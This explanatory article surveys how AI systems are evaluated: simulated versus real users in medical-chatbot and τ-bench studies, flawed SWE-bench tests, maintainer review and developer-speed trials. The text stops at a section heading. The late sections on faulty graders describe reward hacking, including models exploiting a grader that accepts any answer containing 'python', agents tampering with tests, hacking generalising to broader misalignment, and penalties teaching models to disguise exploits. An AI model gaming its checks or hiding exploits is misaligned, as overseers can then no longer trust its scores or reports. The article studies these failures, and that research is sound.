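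The researchers then reran the experiment with a language model playing the patient. It received the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, doing better than the real participants on both. They also behaved far more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated patients chose either the right action in all ten attempts or a wrong one in all ten.

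The simulated patients' scores also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation went with a 10-point difference among people. The coefficient was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and slightly below zero for the conditions. It was low partly because the simulated scores jumped between 0% and 100%, which flattens the slope even when people's scores rise with them. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error were also wide. The results are consistent with a moderate relationship between simulated and real patients' scores, but not with one close enough for the simulation to replace the trial.

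The participants weren't ill, which limits what the trial can show about patients. They earned £2.25 for imagining somebody else's symptoms, while a person with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to get the answer right. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that studies based on written cases aren't enough to judge such tools, and want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms at home as they occur. But the control group was imagining symptoms too, so the lack of real illness doesn't easily explain why it did better than the people with chatbots.

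### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The trial's data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. None of the later studies described here repeats it with current models and members of the public working alone, so they don't directly show whether its results still hold. A Chinese trial, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, may come closest. It compared AI help with an ordinary web search, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to have been published.

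Current models seem less sensitive to how a patient talks. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) presented the same cases in different styles of speech to models including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the style didn't alter their diagnoses. This result is relevant to the two headache messages, but not to the users who left symptoms out, because no real users took part.

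A model that lacks facts can ask for them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's system AMIE interviewed 100 real patients by text before their appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE tracks possible diagnoses and the information it still lacks, and uses both to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarizes its understanding so the patient can correct it. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. AMIE's plans for treatment and tests were as safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and cost-effective.

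These patients were not typical chatbot users. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, each patient had a single complaint, and a physician watched every conversation. More importantly, the 90% figure is for AMIE's list, so the second row of the table above is the right comparison. The study doesn't show what the patients would have concluded on their own, because they all went on to see a doctor.

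The same is true of *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and patients' companions at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot called PreA took each patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations with PreA averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 without it. Specialists also rated these reports much higher than the usual ones, but the usual ones gave only the patient's age and sex. PreA ran on a small, now-outdated OpenAI model, so its success probably came more from its design than from the model's capability.

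*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with an agent that followed a set procedure, both built on the same model. 802 US adults used one or the other in a Google app to prepare for medical appointments. Clinicians and users both rated the agent higher, but their ratings weren't significantly correlated, so the clinicians' ratings couldn't have replaced the users'. The study measured how ready people felt and how good the conversations were, but not whether people understood their medical problems.

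People with medical training do seem to benefit from the models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Medical training probably helps people decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe.

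But physicians also failed to use some of the correct answers available to them. They adopted the model's answer only 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong. Citations made them more likely to trust the model whether it was right or wrong. If a physician thought a cited source supported the model's answer, the chance of adopting correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the chance of resisting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

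The gap has therefore narrowed where the system does the interviewing or a professional reads the result. Nobody has shown that it has narrowed for someone using an ordinary chatbot alone at home. Better conversation also wouldn't be enough if the advice is wrong. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases with no user involved. The product understated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overstated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

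### How τ-bench simulates a customer

Developers usually test customer-service agents with a simulated user. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, for example to return an air purifier. The agent talks to this customer, looks up orders in a database and makes changes, and it must follow the company's rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

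The score therefore depends on both the agent and the model simulating the customer. If the simulated customer gives the order number unprompted, the test doesn't measure whether the agent would have asked for it.

### The test with 451 real customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in all 165 tasks with 451 adults in the United States, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

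The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with four smaller models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, but the researchers attributed this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and for the order number if the customer had it. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave further details only when the agent asked, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered every part of the question at once in full sentences, including that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The differences between the human and simulated customers were large when measured over all the tasks.

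| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contained a polite expression such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposed a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher for simulators that resemble people more closely. It is the average of six scores. Four of them compare behaviour, using counts like those in the table. If a simulator has the value M on some count and people have the value H, then

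similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) ÷ (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. A fifth score compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards. The sixth concerns how often the agent succeeded. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulator − success with people|

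The sixth score is 100 minus this error in percentage points. The researchers also compared separate groups of people with each other to see how high a simulator could reasonably score.

| | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
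| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it was still well below the human figure. The index is a poor guide for a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. GPT-4o had a lower index than GPT-5.1 and wrote less like a person, but it predicted the agent's success better. On that measure, GPT-4o differed from people only slightly more than different groups of people differed from each other.

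Some of the behavioural scores are also crude because they come from matching words and punctuation. A customer who writes "instead", for example, counts as changing approach even if the agent has made no mistake. The researchers also used a language model to discard human conversations in which people had played their roles badly, and in a check it wrongly rejected 6 of 40 good ones. If it mostly discarded confused or careless customers, the remaining people were easier to serve than real customers.

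### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report an improvement of about 9 points by changing only the simulator.

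The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, and used three tasks from each level, 18 in total. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never solved in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

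Luck probably explains part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the tasks at the 0% level were probably just unlucky and would have done better on a retest with any customer. This is the selection effect that the two piles of coins illustrated. It can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% in simulation and the effect would more likely have raised the score on those tasks towards that average.

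The simulation's errors in opposite directions partly cancel out overall. The six levels average 50% in simulation by design, and the agent's overall success rate with US participants was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower. But the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Testing with a single simulated customer can't show this difference. The simulation was also a worse predictor for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for the other US group.

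Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it handle confused customers. However, some of the human errors may come from the role-play, because a participant can forget an item on the instruction sheet that a real customer would be unlikely to forget.

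### Why simulated users tend to be easier

A simulated user's instructions stay in its context throughout the conversation. If a developer simulated the tenant, the instructions would have to mention the promise to repaint the hall, and the simulator would probably bring it up early because the instructions present it as relevant. The real tenant left it out because it didn't seem relevant. To reproduce that omission, the simulator would have to behave as if the fact didn't matter, even though it was in the instructions.

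Most simulators are also models trained to be helpful assistants. That training probably explains much of their politeness and may make them more willing to work around an agent's mistakes. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized and told the agent to add bags to a different booking. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically, since a better assistant isn't necessarily better at being vague or impatient.

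### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Telling the simulator to behave like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and get frustrated. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulation had predicted worst.

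*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a simulated patient that gives less specific answers. Two physicians reviewed ten full conversations and found its vagueness plausible, but they found it odd that some patients suddenly disclosed a symptom late in the conversation and others offered their own diagnosis.

Another approach restricts what the simulator can say. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), the simulated patient has to answer from a medical record, say "don't know" if the record can't answer the question, and deny any symptom the record doesn't mention. With these rules, changing the model that played the patient moved diagnostic accuracy by no more than 2 points in 100 cases, far less than the 9 points in τ-bench. The rules make scores easier to compare, but they don't make the simulated patient more realistic, because real patients forget things and misunderstand questions.

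Developers can also make the assistant depend less on what users volunteer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a Google chatbot that asks about a person's circumstances before answering. The 130 participants preferred it to the model it was built on, even though its questions could delay the answer by several turns. Their preference doesn't show that they made better decisions.

### The case for keeping simulated users

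Time may be a bigger obstacle than money to testing with real users. Participants' pay in the medical trial totaled only about £2,900, but collecting the data took nearly eight weeks. Recruiting for the AMIE study went so slowly that the researchers raised the payments partway through, and the study ran from April to November 2025 to reach 100 patients. A simulated user is available immediately and can repeat a conversation hundreds of times with a single detail changed.

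Simulated users provide the most convincing evidence when they expose a failure. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users sent WhatsApp messages to medical chatbots that decide how urgently someone needs care. In one conversation, the chatbot correctly treated the case as an emergency, but withdrew its warning after the simulated user played the symptom down without giving any new medical information. Real patients play down symptoms too, so the developers have a failure to fix even if nobody knows how often it would happen. Finding no failure would be weaker evidence, because a cooperative simulator may never have tried the behaviour that causes one.

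Two of the successful medical systems were first screened in simulation. AMIE's developers refined it in conversations with simulated patients before any real patient used it. PreA's developers used a simulated experiment to choose between a version designed with patients and doctors and one with extra training on local medical conversations. The version designed with patients and doctors performed better, so they took it into the hospitals.

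Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for agent tests. Developers would compare many agents using simulators, then repeat a smaller set of tasks with human users, covering every domain and including easy and hard cases. Developers would also report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same.

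## Automatic graders as a stand-in for human acceptance

At the end of a τ-bench conversation, a program checks a database to decide whether the agent succeeded. In real work, a person usually has to accept the result. For a software project, that person is a maintainer, who reviews proposed changes and decides which to merge into the code. Software is a good place to compare automatic and human judgment because many projects have automatic tests and a public record of what their maintainers accepted.

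### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request) that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark grades a model's patch with two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The second passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The model doesn't see the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

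The developers who fixed the original issue wrote the tests to check their own patch, not to separate every correct patch from every incorrect one. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened the tasks for unclear descriptions and unsuitable tests, with three reviewing each task. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were still faulty.

A patch can pass the tests and still break other code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed, which may not cover everything the new patch affects. The tests also don't check whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. When METR (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks, the code often worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low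 general quality. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned requirements from maintainers' reviews into separate tests, and many working patches failed them.

### Tests that are too lenient or too strict

Lenient tests pass wrong patches. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the patch had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The benchmark tested only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found this case when they wrote stronger tests for half of the benchmark's tasks. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected about one in five of them. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

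Some of those rejected patches may have been correct. Language models wrote the new tests, and Yu and colleagues tried to remove any that depended on details of the original patch, but the remaining tests may still have been faulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by models were defective and rejected even the original fix.

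Strict tests can fail correct patches. OpenAI cites a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues that the original developers fixed at once, but the task describes only one of them.

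The two kinds of error pull the score in opposite directions. If a is the share of a model's patches that are correct, s is the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and l is the share of incorrect patches that they pass, then

automatic score = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × l

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches and pass 20% of incorrect ones. A weak model that gets 30% of its patches right will score 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. A strong model that gets 90% right will score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%. The tests overstate the weak model's ability by 11 points and understate the strong model's by 7, because the strong model writes fewer incorrect patches for them to pass and more correct ones for them to reject. The order of the models doesn't change as long as these error rates are the same for both. The reshuffled ranking in Yu and colleagues' experiment suggests that the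 rates differ between agents.

### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study that directly compared the automatic grader with maintainers. It paid four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. The patches covered 95 of the 500 issues and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It asked them to review each one as they would a real contribution and either accept it or request changes. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

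Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR included 47 original human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR used this figure to adjust the models' results:

adjusted acceptance = share of patches accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 34% ÷ 0.68 = 50%, meaning they accept its patches half as often as the original human patches.

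After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points without it. From these figures, the average automatic score works out to roughly 58%, and the maintainers' acceptance rate to about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. It got a similar result when it counted as accepted every patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

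The adjustment is rough because the 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this error. The adjusted acceptance rate of the model in the example would be 62% with a baseline of 55%, and 42% with a baseline of 81%. This uncertainty is too small to account for the whole gap, because the baseline would have to be about 39% to close it, far below what the maintainers' decisions suggest.

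The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the issue at all. Newer models mostly made less serious mistakes. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failed patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

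METR stresses that the models had only one attempt. A human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again, so the study doesn't show that models can't write acceptable patches. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects integrated agents' contributions when the agents acted on reviewers' comments, which suggests a second attempt would have closed part of the gap. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have, and they could have recognized some of the old human patches.

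METR considers its result on the trend weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers included only models that were the best available at their release.

All five models are now out of date, but there is some evidence that a gap remains with newer ones. *Senior SWE-Bench*, from Snorkel AI, a company that sells training and test data, also covers whether code fits a project's conventions. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61.8% of tasks by the basic standard and 39.3% by a stricter one called "tasteful", while GPT-6 Astra solved 60% and 36.8%. The tasks and grading differ from METR's, so the size of this gap isn't comparable with the earlier one.

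Another approach is to build the maintainers' standards into the grader. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader combines hidden tests with a list of criteria written by a maintainer. This should catch more of what reviewers care about, though a maintainer can't foresee every flaw a patch might have. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

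### Acceptance is a proxy too

Maintainers can accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make software faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. Nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that the patches' own tests didn't cover.

Records of real merges can also be misleading. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' performance patches and 65% of people's, a much smaller gap than one might expect from METR's study. But the median time to merge an agent's patch was 0.03 hours, or under two minutes, so many of those patches can't have had a careful review.

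### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests required code details that the task hadn't specified in 35.5% of the audited tasks and extra functions in 18.8%, while 5.1% had other problems. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. But the faulty tasks it found already make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate.

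This audit also matters for METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. If strict tests are common, that assumption makes the models look worse than they are. In a small check, METR found that the grader had rejected valid patches for 1 of 27 issues. The rate may well be higher for stronger models, whose failed patches are more likely to be correct.

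OpenAI also found that the models had been trained on some of the answers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. Memorization is especially useful when tests are too strict, because a model trained on the original patch can reproduce the function name that the task leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned the Django version that had introduced a feature the tests required but the task didn't explicitly ask for. A higher score could therefore reflect more training on the benchmark rather than better programming ability.

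### The replacement had similar faults

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, recounts that OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after five months. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict or check only part of the work, and others have incomplete or misleading instructions. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with a record of checks for such flaws, and criticizes OpenAI for publishing its overall findings on both benchmarks without its verdicts on individual tasks.

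*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. When engineers corrected an instruction, they stated only what the program should do, not how the original patch did it. For repairs from this engineer review, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to write a working patch from the new instruction alone.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect on scores |
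|---|---|---|---|
| Grading program or setup | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests miss part of the work | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores were about seven times as common as faults that raise them, perhaps partly because of how people find faults. When a test rejects a correct patch, someone may investigate the failure, but an incorrect patch that passes looks like any other success. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found that 23 would still pass a wrong patch.

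Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, so most of the best models' apparent limits were due to faults in the benchmark. The grader still consists of tests, so the score doesn't measure how many of the model's patches maintainers would merge.

### METR's trial of developer speed

Companies buy coding tools mainly to get more work done, and neither a test nor a maintainer's verdict on one patch measures that. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR to measure it. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

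Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so they were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

At the time, the best models could complete about 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. METR later wrote that the gap between tests and maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If a patch works but doesn't meet a project's standards, the developer has to spend time fixing or redoing it. The trial was also a hard case for AI, since the developers knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards. Becker and colleagues say the trial doesn't show that AI is unhelpful in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

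METR (2026) reported on a second experiment in February 2026, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, though neither rules out a slight slowdown. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The mix of tasks was therefore unrepresentative, with too few of those on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made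 recruiting harder.

In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added to their work, perhaps because they had the first trial's results in mind.

### When a faulty grader trains a model

If developers train a model on faulty tests, the errors change the model itself. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the grader gives each of the model's attempts at a problem a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program then calculates

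advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four patches. One is correct and passes, one is incorrect but passes a lenient test, and two fail. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives both passing patches an advantage of +1 and both failures −1. Training therefore reinforces the incorrect patch as much as the correct one. If all four had passed, the rewards would have been identical and the model would have learned nothing, however many of the patches were incorrect.

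How much this matters depends more on the kind of error than on how often it happens, according to Gupta and Joshi. If the grader makes mistakes at random, correct attempts still earn more than incorrect ones on average. The difference between them is

J = 1 − s − l

where s and l are the error rates from before. With the earlier rates of 10% and 20%, J is 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still points the right way. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the grader had given reversed verdicts on 40% of the training questions. With correct verdicts it reached 75.9%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes its title from findings of this kind, but notes that its controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

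Real tests do make some errors consistently. The Django test would pass a patch without the password conversion every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by training small models on sums with a deliberately faulty grader. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as usual. When it accepted answers that were merely close, the models stopped improving once they had learned to get close, because nearly every attempt passed.

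The worst case came from a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python". One model learned to write what looked like a computer program followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model put that word at the start of otherwise normal working and still reached 64.3%. A grader with a low error rate at the start of training can therefore become unreliable as the model learns to produce the answers that the grader gets wrong.

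Lenient tests don't always do this much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small model on the same programming problems with two sets of tests, the original with about three tests per problem and another with about 105. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang audited contained real bugs. Yet the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new problems.

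The model had made the same mistakes before training, and training didn't make them more common, so Zhang concludes that it wasn't learning to exploit the tests. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so the result may not hold for a more capable model trained for longer.

Training sets also contain overly strict tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. AI models wrote alternative fixes that followed the instructions. In 1,091 of the tasks, the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the two auditing models judged correct.

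Developers often use another language model to grade work that tests can't check. It can judge style or clarity, but it also makes errors. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which a fixed program for checking mathematics answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of incorrect ones. That gives a J of about 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the model. Adding more models as judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In another study, nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

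### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. It can look deliberate, as when a coding agent tampers with its tests, but in the arithmetic models it happened simply because training gradually shifted them towards outputs that the grader accepted.

The effects may extend beyond the tests. Zhang cites a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become broadly misaligned, meaning that it also acts against its developers' intentions in other situations. A faulty programming test could then affect how a model advises a tenant. Zhang suggests that this spread depends on the model's behaviour resembling cheating. The buggy programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, so they may not carry the same risk, but the experiment didn't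 test this.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that penalizing a model whenever a monitor detects hacking can teach it to disguise the hacking, and that false alarms punish valid solutions. Strengthening the tests before training helps, but some flaws appear only once the model is good enough to find them. Their method leaves the reward for the suspicious attempt unchanged and repairs the grader while training continues. Each repair has to block the exploit and still accept valid solutions. The method can fix only the flaws that its automatic checks detect, so a model could still learn to exploit any they miss.

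## Which tasks are tested and what a human score means

The need for a grader also affects which tasks a test includes. Work is easiest to test if it is digital, takes hours rather than months, comes with all the necessary information, and ends in something a program can check. A tester might therefore include calculating the interest owed on the tenant's deposit but leave out deciding whether the money is worth fighting for.

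In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) don't want the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" (an RPG is a role-playing game) because it offers nothing objective to check. They would rather have the agent rebuild an existing game, so that a program can compare the copy's map and characters with the original's. Rebuilding a game, unlike designing one, doesn't require the agent to decide what would make a good game.

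Testers also tend to avoid tasks that models already do well, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Leaving out these tasks makes models look worse at a job than they are. Favouring checkable tasks probably makes them look better, because models get much of their training on such tasks.

### How researchers chose tasks for 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks shows how common these habits are. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these by hand, kept 445, and answered the same 21 questions about each.

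Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. But nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

| How researchers chose the test items | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Picked items strategically from a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
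| Filtered a larger set by fixed rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Took whatever data was readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Drew items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The score supports an inference to other cases only if the researchers sampled randomly, and then only to cases in the collection they sampled from. That collection might be a database of academic text rather than the tasks a lawyer does in a week. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 81.3% used exact matching against an answer key as part of their scoring, which fits the preference for work that is easy to grade.

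The percentages are approximate, because one reviewer assessed most of the papers. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and its coverage ends before most of the recent tests of professional work.

### Mercor's map of American jobs

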